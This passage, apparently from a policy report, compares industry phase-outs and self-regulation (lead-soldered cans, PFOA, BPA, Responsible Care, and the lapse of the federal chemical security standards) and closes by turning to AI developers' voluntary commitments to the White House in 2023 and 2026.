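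Testing the seam works much better than testing the food. The amount of lead in the food varies from can to can, more than fourfold in the nectar from San Diego, so one clean sample proves little about the next can. But every can from a soldering line has a soldered seam. The seam test also left importers little to argue about, because the amount of lead that had reached the food no longer mattered.

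The ban also shifted the burden of proof. Any food additive is legally unsafe unless a regulation or another formal clearance permits it, according to the FDA's *Import Alert 99-45* (2025). Without the prior sanction, lead solder was an unpermitted additive, so inspectors only needed to show that a can contained it, not that the can was dangerous.

After a positive test, the FDA could add the firm to a list, and inspectors could then detain its later shipments without examining them. By April 2006 the list covered seven countries. Leaving aside companies that appeared only as shippers or distributors, it had 19 entries:

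- Five were for single firms in Chile, Fiji, India, Latvia and Morocco, all added in 1998 or 1999. The products were mackerel, sardines, condensed milk and a vegetable preserve.
- Eleven were for Russia, mostly for fish, fish roe and condensed milk. The FDA added eight of them on one day, 4 October 2004.
- Three were for Ukraine, for condensed milk and canned fish. The last of these dates from March 2006, more than ten years after the ban took effect.

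A few of these entries may be the same plant under two names, since some of the Russian firms had the same address or nearly identical names. The burst of listings in October 2004 looks more like the result of an inspection campaign than of eight canneries developing problems at the same time.

None of the six countries that had told the FDA about their plans is on the list. This is modest evidence that their canners converted as they had said they would, but inspectors test only some shipments, and a firm can get off the list by showing that it has fixed the problem. For example, a Mexican cannery that was caught in 1996 and converted by 2000 would not have been on the list in 2006.

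The firms that held out longest were mostly in the former Soviet Union. They probably held out because they sold most of their output at home or to neighbouring countries and only a little to the United States, perhaps for emigrants. Losing the American market would cost such a firm less than a new welding line, so the FDA's power to keep its cans out of the country gave it little reason to change them.

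It is unclear whether Import Alert 99-12 still exists as a separate list. The FDA has been merging its alerts, and by 2025 it had shut one down and moved Mexican ceramics with lead from it to 99-45, the general alert for unsafe additives. Soldered cans would fit there too, since the legal charge is the same. The FDA's *Import Alert 99-48* (2025), on chemical contamination, refers inspectors to 99-45 for additives and 99-42 for heavy metals. It doesn't mention 99-12, but it gives the other two only as examples. The only Russian products in the FDA's *Import Alert 99-42* (2026) are two brands of cinnamon. Closing 99-12 would not make the cans legal, because the prohibition comes from the 1995 regulation and an import alert creates no legal requirements of its own.

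### How much lead makes a lead solder?

The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), a US advocacy group, and ten other organisations petitioned the FDA in December 2020 to ban added lead in anything that touches food. They argued that the 1995 rule neither defined "lead solder" nor limited the lead in whatever replaced it. Congress had limited the lead in solder for drinking-water pipes to 0.2% in 1986.

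They overstated their case on the definition. The regulation describes lead solders as "alloys of metals that include lead", which read literally covers any solder with any lead in it. Their better objection is that it sets no maximum lead content. Tin can contain traces of lead as an impurity, so someone has to set a limit, and in practice the limit may have been whatever the seam test could detect. Tom Neltner, the Environmental Defense Fund's chemicals policy director, suspects that can makers adopted the plumbing standard. According to his *It's time to eliminate lead from tin coating and solder*, the FDA's guidance to restaurants and shops allowed solder with 0.2% lead as late as 2017. A milligram and a half of such solder contains 3 micrograms of lead, which by 2020 was the FDA's daily limit for a child.

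The petitioners' evidence came from the FDA's testing of ordinary foods between 2014 and 2017. Of 242 samples of canned food, 48% had detectable lead. The agency tested peaches, pears and pineapple both canned and fresh or frozen, and found lead in 41 of 42 canned samples and 1 of 31 fresh or frozen ones. Even if the fruit came from different orchards, that could hardly explain so large a gap, so something in canning was adding lead.

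The pattern fits the tin coating better than solder, which Neltner thought was the most likely source. Canners often pack pale fruit directly against the tin, without the synthetic lining that separates other foods from the metal. Canned corn, green beans and tuna rarely had detectable lead. If the seams were the source, we would expect lead in those cans too. Welded and two-piece cans also have no soldered side seam.

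The amounts of lead were also probably small. The newer tests could detect lead at 1 to 3 parts per billion, about a hundredth of the average level in the old soldered cans, and the petitioners counted how often lead appeared rather than how much there was. The petitioners would reply that the standard had changed. By 2020 the FDA accepted that scientists had found no safe level of lead in a child's blood, and the law on additives requires reasonable certainty of no harm.

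They wanted the FDA to presume that a manufacturer had added lead deliberately if a material contained more than 100 parts per million of lead. The regulation they drafted instead sets the threshold at 100 micrograms per kilogram, which is a thousand times stricter and presumably a mistake. The stricter threshold might rule out tin that can makers regard as pure.

The Environmental Defense Fund noted that the FDA made the same omission with lead foil on wine bottles, banning the foil in 1996 without limiting the lead in its replacement. Many producers in the United States and Europe had already stopped using the foil by the time the FDA was considering a ban, FDA Consumer reported in 1993. In both cases, the agency banned a material that most of the industry had already given up and did not look closely at its replacement.

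The FDA had until June 2021 to decide how to proceed with the petition. Granting it would be a bigger step than the 1995 ban, at least for American firms. Can makers still coat food cans with tin, so they might have to buy purer metal or line every can of peaches.

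## PFOA and BPA: two later US phase-outs

Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) is a synthetic chemical that manufacturers used mainly to make fluoropolymers, the plastics that coat non-stick pans. Stain- and water-resistant treatments for carpets and clothing used related compounds, some of which can break down into PFOA. PFOA belongs to the PFAS, a family of chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. The human body needs 2.3 to 3.8 years to clear half of the PFOA in it, and researchers have linked exposure to kidney and testicular cancer, thyroid disorders and weaker responses to vaccines.

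The large American producers gave up PFOA before any rule required it, as the can makers had done with lead solder. But unlike the can makers, they had no replacement ready that was likely to save them money.

### Eight companies and a 95% cut

3M was the first to exit, announcing in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS. This didn't end American production of PFOA, because DuPont, which had been buying its supply from 3M, began making its own in North Carolina in 2002.

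In January 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought commitments from the whole industry. It asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to cut PFOA and related long-chain chemicals in both factory emissions and products by 95% by 2010, and to work toward eliminating them by 2015. All eight had agreed by 1 March. The earlier, March 2025 version of EPA's *Fact Sheet* on this stewardship programme says the commitments covered each company's operations worldwide. A company therefore couldn't meet its target by moving production to one of its own plants abroad.

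The companies were under more pressure than the can makers had been. A month before the programme began, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's charges that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks. It had also recently settled a lawsuit by residents over drinking water contaminated by its West Virginia plant. Legal liability and the threat of regulation probably explain this phase-out better than cost savings do, especially since the industry had to develop substitutes and get them through EPA's review of new chemicals.

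The companies' performance is harder to establish than it was for cans. In interim results reported by ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, EPA named only four of the eight companies as having met the 2010 target. *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, by the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council, a coalition of state regulators, reports that EPA had indicated all eight met it. EPA itself says only that all the participating companies "state that they met" the goals.

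Outsiders had little to check those statements against, because the companies published percentage reductions and gave EPA the supporting detail as confidential business information. Most companies measured their reductions from 2000, but some used other years or several baselines at once.

EPA also collects production data from chemical makers, but a site generally has to report only if it makes or imports at least 25,000 pounds of a chemical. That much PFOA would be enough to contaminate about 2,800 cubic kilometres of water, considerably more than Lake Ontario holds, at the drinking-water limit of 4 parts per trillion that EPA set in 2024.

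Blood tests are a check that doesn't depend on the companies. In the CDC's national surveys, average PFOA in blood fell from about 5.2 micrograms per litre in 1999–2000 to about 1.4 in 2017–2018, so the phase-out almost certainly did a lot of good. But over the last four of those years the average fell by only about a quarter. If people had stopped taking in PFOA altogether, it should have fallen by 50 to 70%. Some continuing exposure must have come from old carpets and polluted water, and some perhaps from imports or producers outside the programme.

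### A rule for everyone else

EPA proposed a rule in January 2015, when the eight companies had nearly finished their phase-out. In *Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Carboxylate and Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonate Chemical Substances* (2015), the agency wrote that it intended to "follow and codify" the voluntary commitment. DuPont, the last company known to make PFOA in the United States, had stopped in 2013.

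Jim Jones, the EPA official in charge of chemical safety, said the rule would apply to "all importers and other domestic manufacturers", according to the National Law Review's *EPA’s Actions to Restrict PFOA and Similar Chemicals Yield Significant Human Health* (2015).

EPA knew of one American company outside the programme that still made long-chain chemicals, in small amounts and mostly for firefighting foam. It had already submitted substitutes for review. EPA thought any other holdouts would soon have to stop, because they most likely bought their raw materials from the eight companies that were leaving. This argument was sensible, and a better reason for optimism than any the FDA had with foreign canners, but it failed in a case EPA hadn't considered.

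EPA took another five and a half years to finish the rule, and might have taken longer if Congress hadn't set a deadline of June 2020 in a defence bill. EPA published *Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Carboxylate and Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonate Chemical Substances* (2020) that July, nearly seven years after DuPont stopped. The comparable delay for lead-soldered cans was about three and a half years.

It is a "significant new use rule", which is weaker than a ban. A company that wants to start or resume a covered use must notify EPA at least 90 days ahead, and can't begin until the agency has reviewed the risk and taken any action the law requires. The rule covers:

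- making, importing or processing PFOA, and most other long-chain chemicals in its class, for any use that was not already going on when EPA proposed the rule in January 2015;
- the same activities for a list of chemicals that the eight companies had promised to give up, if the use had ended by the close of 2015;
- importing goods that have PFOA or the listed chemicals in a surface coating;
- importing carpets that contain perfluoroalkyl sulfonates, the group that includes PFOS.

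By law, a significant new use rule can't cover an ongoing use, so companies had good reason to tell EPA about their existing uses, and several did. The Semiconductor Industry Association, for example, reported in its *Comments on Proposed Significant New Use Rule* (2015) that chip makers used these chemicals in manufacturing and also imported articles. EPA checked such claims and wrote exclusions for the ones it accepted. To keep companies from starting new uses before the rule was final, it counted any use that began after the proposal as new.

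EPA excluded imported goods containing fluoropolymers because in 2015 it believed that foreign firms were still making some fluoropolymers with PFOA. It later heard that firms had stopped using PFOA for some of these materials, but it couldn't simply add them to the final rule because it had never proposed to cover them. A foreign company therefore appears to need no permission to sell non-stick pans made with PFOA in the United States, even though these are the product most people associate with the chemical.

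EPA also narrowed the rule between the two versions. The 2015 proposal covered the listed chemicals and PFOA in nearly all imported articles, but in 2016 Congress amended the law to require a finding that people might be exposed through the articles. EPA made that finding only for surface coatings. In its comments, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2020) asked EPA to keep the broader coverage. EPA replied, in effect, that the narrowing made little difference because it knew of hardly any other uses in articles.

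The direct costs are small. A notice costs a large company about $23,000 and a small one about $10,000, and a company has to file one only if it wants to bring a use back. Importers' costs are harder to estimate, because many don't know what is in the coatings they buy. A laboratory test averages $150 per article, so a retailer with 200 imported product lines would pay $30,000 to test each one once. EPA did not estimate a total, because it couldn't predict how many importers would test their products.

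Some importers of coated goods may not comply. They don't have to certify at the border that a shipment complies, and an inspector can't see PFOA on a jacket the way one can see solder on a can. Foreign supply also mattered, because factories releasing PFOA and similar chemicals had been shifting since about 2002 from North America, Europe and Japan to Asia, especially China. In 2019, the members of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that the United States has never ratified, constrained those factories more directly by agreeing to eliminate PFOA with some exemptions.

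### PFOA that nobody set out to make

Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, treats plastic containers with fluorine so that pesticides, cleaners and fuels don't seep through the walls. The treatment also produces PFOA and several related chemicals. *US Appeals Court Vacates EPA TSCA Orders to Halt Use of PFAS* (2024), by ASDWA, an association of state drinking-water officials, reports that EPA linked the containers to contaminated water in Easton, Massachusetts. EPA later concluded that PFOA and two other chemicals from the process posed a risk that only a prohibition could prevent.

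EPA accused Inhance of violating the 2020 rule and sued. In December 2023, EPA's *Orders for a Significant New Use of Certain Chemical Substances* directed the company to stop producing PFOA and eight related chemicals.

But Inhance had been fluorinating containers since 1983, according to Justia's summary of *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024). In March 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the orders. The court decided that EPA can't treat an ongoing use as a new one, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains. To stop an ongoing use, the agency must use a different part of the law, which requires it to weigh costs against benefits first.

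The 2020 rule can therefore keep companies that gave up PFOA from quietly returning to it, but it does little to stop a company that never gave it up. EPA's theory about raw materials didn't hold for Inhance, which was making PFOA from fluorine and ordinary plastic and needed nothing from the eight companies.

For years EPA told the public that PFOA was no longer manufactured in or imported into the United States. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, filed a formal complaint about this claim in October 2025. According to PEER's *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026), the agency agreed in September 2026 to remove it. EPA now says that the participating companies have phased out PFOA but that others may still produce, import and use it.

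PEER calls this an admission that American companies still make PFOA. The new wording doesn't go quite that far, but EPA almost certainly believed that at least one did, since it ordered Inhance to stop producing it. PEER also argues that EPA used the supposed phase-out to justify delaying regulation. If so, a commitment by eight companies helped delay regulation of a ninth that had made no commitment. The FDA similarly left the petition for warning labels on soldered cans unanswered, although the can makers really had nearly finished phasing out lead solder.

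The US has since adopted stricter rules on PFOA, but they deal mostly with existing pollution. Besides the 2024 drinking-water limit, EPA designated PFOA a hazardous substance under the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up contaminated sites. Landfill operators and other waste companies challenged the designation because it exposed them to liability, but judges rejected the challenge in August 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*). Water utilities and landfills therefore bear part of the cost of dealing with PFOA, although they did not make it.

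### Baby bottles

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a building block of polycarbonate, a hard clear plastic, and of the epoxy resins that line food cans. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, which made parents uneasy about polycarbonate baby bottles. Canada announced in 2008 that it would ban these bottles, and large American retailers began to drop them the same year. In March 2009 six of the largest bottle makers told the attorneys general of three states that they would stop using BPA in bottles sold in the United States.

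Minnesota banned the bottles in 2009 without waiting to see whether the rest of the market followed. Several other states did the same, and California joined them in October 2011. Within days, the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association, announced that it had asked the FDA to withdraw its authorisation for polycarbonate in baby bottles and spill-proof cups. The FDA agreed in July 2012.

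BPA's main defenders asked for this even though they hadn't changed their minds about its safety. American food law lets anyone petition the FDA to delete an authorisation because companies have completely abandoned the use in the US market. The FDA then doesn't have to decide whether the substance is harmful, and it didn't do so here. In March 2012 it had turned down a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which cited health risks and asked for a ban on BPA in all food packaging. Less than four months later it granted the industry's narrower request, which was based on abandonment and didn't concede any health risk.

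The council said that confusion over whether baby bottles still contained BPA had become a distraction for consumers and legislators. That was probably sincere, but it was also convenient, because the council's members still sold BPA for many other products and baby bottles were especially hard to defend in a state legislature. This resembles the pre-emption that Maxwell and colleagues describe, except that here the industry used a federal rule as the small concession. The rule covered a market the industry had already lost, and perhaps the industry hoped that conceding it would help keep the others.

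The rule came a little over three years after the brands' announcement and cost the established bottle makers essentially nothing. It also barred foreign firms from selling polycarbonate bottles in the US later, though none was doing so at the time if the abandonment was as complete as the petition claimed. In 2013 the FDA also withdrew its authorisation for BPA-based linings in infant formula packaging on the ground of abandonment. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman who did think BPA was dangerous, had filed that petition. An industry's supporters and critics can use this procedure equally well, but only after the industry has abandoned the use in question.

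### Can linings in the United States and Europe

Can linings were much harder to change than bottles. A lining has to survive cooking in the sealed can and then years of contact with the food, which is especially difficult when the food is acidic. Eden Foods, an organic food company, switched its canned beans to a lining made with plant resins in 1999. It paid about 2 cents more per can and couldn't find a version that worked for tomatoes.

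Most of the industry moved much later. In 2016, health and environmental organisations tested 192 cans from American and Canadian shops and found BPA-based linings in 67% of them. This is compatible with about 90% of US food cans being free of BPA linings by 2018, since Campbell's and other large brands were converting at about that time and shops still had older cans to sell. But the 90% figure comes from the industry, and the test covered only cans that campaigners bought.

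Consumer demand probably explains much of the switch away from BPA, but California also helped. In 2015 the state added BPA to its Proposition 65 list, and food companies did not want a warning about reproductive harm displayed next to their products.

No general federal ban has followed. Neither of the FDA's usual routes to a ban was open, since it couldn't find the use abandoned while some canners continued, and its official view has been that BPA is safe at the levels found in food. American firms were making more than 20 billion food cans a year in 1990, and if the number is still similar, the remaining tenth would be over 2 billion cans a year.

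The European Union started from the science and reached the opposite result. In 2023 its food safety agency cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times less than before. Germany's risk-assessment institute disagreed and proposed a limit a thousand times higher, still well below the old EU figure. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA in nearly all materials that touch food, including can linings.

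The ban covers imported canned food as well as cans made in Europe. Most single-use packaging had to comply by July 2026, and packaging for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish has until January 2028. To keep their European customers, canners abroad must use compliant linings and have the paperwork to prove it. For an American exporter that had already converted, this should mostly mean paperwork. A tuna cannery in Asia that still uses the old epoxy has to change its lining, at least for the cans it sends to Europe.

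The EU's BPA rule seems to have burdened foreign canners as the lead ban did, but it also imposed costs on the many European canners that hadn't finished converting, which is one reason the EU allowed so much time. Regulators didn't need to wait for industry to abandon BPA first.

### Were the substitutes safer?

The PFOA substitutes were probably an improvement, though a smaller one than their makers suggested. Most are PFAS with shorter carbon chains, which generally leave the body faster. Jessica Bowman of the FluoroCouncil, which represented the makers, defended them in a scientific journal. Her *Response to “Comment on ‘Fluorotechnology Is Critical to Modern Life’”* (2015) argued that regulators had found the substitutes safe for their intended uses, and that restricting them too would only keep the long-chain chemicals on the market for longer. Her warning that phase-outs can stall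 is fair, but the companies she represented had just paid to develop the replacements and had a financial interest in defending them.

The safety comparison between PFOA and GenX, which DuPont introduced to replace PFOA in making fluoropolymers, is unsettled. In 2021 EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Its figure for PFOA at the time was 20, so GenX looked several times worse. By 2024 EPA had cut the PFOA figure to 0.03, which made GenX look a hundred times better. The comparison reversed because scientists had learned more about PFOA, partly because people had been exposed to it for decades.

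By then GenX had also been found in the drinking water of Wilmington, North Carolina, downstream of the plant that made it. EPA limited GenX in drinking water to 10 parts per trillion in 2024. The New Lede's *The EPA says they want “PFAS Out”* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw that limit and three others while keeping those for PFOA and PFOS. EPA's stated reason was that the previous administration had not allowed proper public comment, so the proposal is not evidence that GenX is safe.

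The record for BPA is just as mixed. Some manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that has similar hormonal effects and that the EU now classifies as toxic to reproduction. Most baby bottles are now made of polypropylene, which contains no bisphenols. Researchers in Dublin found in 2020 that these bottles could shed up to 16 million plastic particles per litre when parents prepared formula in them, but it is unknown whether this harms babies.

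The 2016 survey found that some can linings used vinyl plastics, whose main ingredient causes cancer in factory workers. Valspar, a coatings company, did better by having independent scientists test its new epoxy for oestrogen-like effects before it reached the market, and they found none. Such testing costs far less than converting a national industry twice, but neither the 2020 PFOA rule nor the FDA's abandonment procedure requires it. The EU's ban goes further by also restricting other bisphenols known to be hazardous.

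### What the three outcomes support

| | PFOA | BPA in baby bottles | BPA in US can linings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From exit to federal rule | Nearly 7 years after DuPont stopped | A little over 3 years after the main brands' announcement | No general rule |
| Who asked for a rule | EPA proposed it and Congress set a deadline | The chemical industry | Environmental and health groups |
| Who bore the cost of the rule | Mainly importers and firms wishing to resume old uses | Almost nobody | Nobody |
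| Were the substitutes safer? | Probably, but some are also harmful | Mostly, with some doubtful replacements | Uncertain, and different for each lining |

These cases show that an almost complete voluntary exit can be followed by a rule that restricts newcomers, a rule that only records the exit, or no federal rule at all, but we can't infer from them how often a rule follows a voluntary exit.

The two later phase-outs also suggest why the can ban was unusual. The FDA banned lead solder because it might injure health, so the ban reached canners who were still using it. The PFOA rule and the BPA withdrawal for baby bottles rested on legal powers that apply only to uses that have already stopped. Such rules are easy to pass after a voluntary phase-out because the companies that complied lose nothing, but the rules can do little about a holdout. To stop Inhance, or the canners who still use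 BPA, a regulator would have to show that the harm justifies a restriction, and the voluntary exit of every other company doesn't show that.

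## Responsible Care: chemical makers' commitments about conduct

Members of Responsible Care promise to run their plants safely, cut pollution and listen to their neighbours for as long as they are members, whereas can makers had to convert from lead solder only once. AI developers' promises to test each new model are also about conduct, so Responsible Care is a closer comparison than the can phase-out.

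In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers introduced Responsible Care to their members in 1986, and the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later adopted it too. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme for the association, dates the US adoption to October 1988, while King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) dates it to 1989. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

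The companies had a shared reputation to repair. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant, so a careful company could lose public trust because of a careless competitor's accident. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public or government distrusted or thought unsafe. In other industries, an association has little reason to make such demands, since a firm that dislikes them can leave and still benefit from the association's lobbying.

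### What members promised

The US programme had six codes: pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, product stewardship, and community awareness and emergency response. Together they listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialist staff but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

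Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

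US nuclear operators had a tougher arrangement. Their industry body twice showed its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had no comparable link to a regulator.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' toxic emissions. After matching the data with employment records, they had 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The other chemical firms were the comparison group.

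For each plant, King and Lenox added up the emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They based the weights on how large a spill must be before a company has to report it, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted the plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

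From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the estimated gap grew, but the margin of error grew more, so the result was no longer significant. This estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members down, and more confident that it hadn't sped them up.

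King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the programme began, and members' by less than 2. The researchers suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to non-members.

If members reported their emissions more carefully, or needed fewer workers for the same output, they would also have looked dirtier for their size in 1990 than they really were.

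In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with the broader problem that firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. They looked for pressures that would push a firm into the programme without directly changing what a particular plant emitted. For instance, if local politics forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow might find it cheaper to join, and its Louisiana plant would then become a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

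In the version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. The estimate could be wrong if Dow, for example, responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, because the method would then attribute the added pollution in Louisiana to Responsible Care.

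The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, with somewhat fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis, and an increase of 7 to 9% in air pollution in a few. Before any adjustment, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The case against the programme therefore depends on the adjustments, which are probably right in direction because members tended to be large firms in dirty branches of the industry, where new clean-air rules would have forced many cuts anyway. But neither study gives much reason to trust a precise figure for the harm.

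The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants outside the programme. The estimated reduction is about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69%, by one statistical method and only 0.66 per 100 by another. Even the lower estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year. A likely reason for the better record on accidents is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions and may never notice it.

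### Joining for the badge

Adverse selection occurs when an offer appeals most to the people or firms one would least want to accept it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that public trust would be worth 8 to a clean chemical firm and 2 to a dirty one if people could tell them apart. If people see only a membership badge, and half the members are dirty, the badge is worth about 5 to everyone. A dirty firm gains 3 by joining. A clean firm that could prove its record some other way loses 3 by staying, so it leaves, and the badge becomes worth less to the remaining firms.

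King and Lenox found that members in 1990 polluted more than other firms of the same size in the same branch, which they took as a sign of adverse selection. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the association required all its members to adopt the programme. Many of the 1990 members had presumably joined earlier, for lobbying or other services, before membership signalled a commitment to Responsible Care.

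Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox did not see dirty firms rushing to join or clean firms rushing to leave. Clean firms may have stayed because the public judged the whole industry together, so leaving would not have improved their reputation.

Members' slow improvement fits moral hazard at least as well, in which a firm, whatever its record, makes less effort after joining because membership protects it from criticism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as a separate problem. Screening applicants can keep weak performers out, but only continued checks can stop existing members from slackening.

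### Outside certification

In 2002 the association redesigned the programme to require members to publish performance data and have outside auditors certify their headquarters and some of their plants. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the study with a direct role in reforming Responsible Care.

Another reason for the redesign, according to Phillips, was that the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002. These are the association's own figures, and they don't show that regulators copied the codes. But they suggest that a voluntary programme has to keep raising its demands if it is to require more than the law does.

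Third-party certification, which became mandatory in 2005, had little measurable effect. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible change in emissions from certification at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found a similar result for accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies measured only what certification added, so the accident result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that members had fewer accidents.

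A benefit might have taken longer to appear. In 2006 Phillips estimated that auditors had certified only about 100 plants, and the association expected about 300 by the end of 2007. But the more likely problem is that auditors checked whether a company had a proper system for managing safety and pollution, which it could have without emitting any less. During the debate over the redesign, some members had warned that it would lead to paperwork and that such systems had not been shown to improve performance.

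The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, we cannot tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

### Why members asked for a security law

After the attacks of September 2001, the association added a security code to Responsible Care that required members to assess their plants' vulnerability and then make improvements. MHL News' *Safety in chemical industry's numbers* reported that all 140 members had completed their assessments and met the association's deadline of 31 December 2003 for improving their highest-priority sites. That account came from the association itself, and a witness told the Senate in 2005 that journalists had found lax security at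 several members' plants. Still, the security code set a definite task with a deadline, which the pollution code had never done.

Even if every member had complied fully, most dangerous sites would not have been covered. Members had about 90% of US chemical production capacity, but in March 2003 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that they had only about 7% of the facilities required to prepare risk-management plans under the Clean Air Act. Many of the others presumably used or stored chemicals without making them. No federal agency was monitoring security measures at any of these sites, and a year later GAO still described the industry's preparedness as unknown.

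Bulk Transporter's *ACC backs chemical security legislation* (2005) reported that the association wanted a law with national standards, compulsory security plans, and federal powers to inspect and enforce. Its members had spent more than $2 billion on security, and it wanted competitors to face the same requirements, according to ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005). In a statement published by SecurityInfoWatch, its president called for the law to cover "all companies across America that make or handle chemicals".

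Members seem to have wanted a binding rule largely because of free riders. They were paying for security while many other sites had no obligation to, and an attack on one of those sites could have turned the public against the whole industry. Anthropic may have had a similar motive for endorsing SB 53.

The association probably also wanted to influence a rule that was coming anyway. By July 2005 the debate had moved from whether to regulate to how, according to EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing, Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules* (2005). The industry's support was qualified, and its witness wanted the Department of Homeland Security to be in charge. ISHN's *Look for laws to tighten chemical plant security* reported that EPA believed it might already have the power to require security improvements. A new law was therefore a chance to get a different regulator.

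### The law that expired

Congress authorised federal standards in 2006, and the department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards the next year. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that officials designated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. These facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards, accept inspections, and get staff with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

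The authority was temporary, and Congress had renewed it four times, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act*. HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire* reported that President Trump signed one renewal a day before the deadline. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another renewal, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, the Senate left for its summer recess, and the authority lapsed.

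Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported Paul's argument that nobody would notice the lapse because companies would not tear down the fences they had already built. He was probably right about the fences, but alarms and background checks need continuing attention, and inspectors had been finding unmonitored alarms and incomplete checks. The lapse also ended the watchlist checks, which had covered about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. These cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each person found. Companies can't do these checks themselves because they have no access to the watchlist.

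Paul also said that national regulations favour big companies and keep small ones out of the market. This is Salop and Scheffman's concern about raising rivals' costs, and the fact that large producers had asked for the rule gives some reason to suspect this. But several trade groups with small companies among their members also supported renewal. Losing the watchlist checks also gave companies a reason, unrelated to competitors, to want the programme back.

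In September 2026 GAO still described the programme as discontinued. High-risk facilities now decide for themselves what security they need. The agency that ran the standards offers voluntary help, but its chemical-sector staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. GAO recommended a voluntary version of the watchlist checks, and the department did not agree. It is unknown whether plants have become less secure, because the agency has not assessed the effects and no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form GAO could use.

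The ban on lead-soldered cans had no expiry date, so it stayed in force without another vote. Congress had to renew the security standards every few years, and they lapsed in 2023 despite support from the industry and almost the entire House. An AI safety law with an expiry date could also lapse, even if the companies it covers want to keep it.

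## AI companies' commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Members of Responsible Care promised to follow its codes for as long as they belonged to the association. When AI developers made their first joint promises to the US government in July 2023, they instead said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Three years later, several of the same companies signed a second set at the White House that was much less closely tied to legislation.

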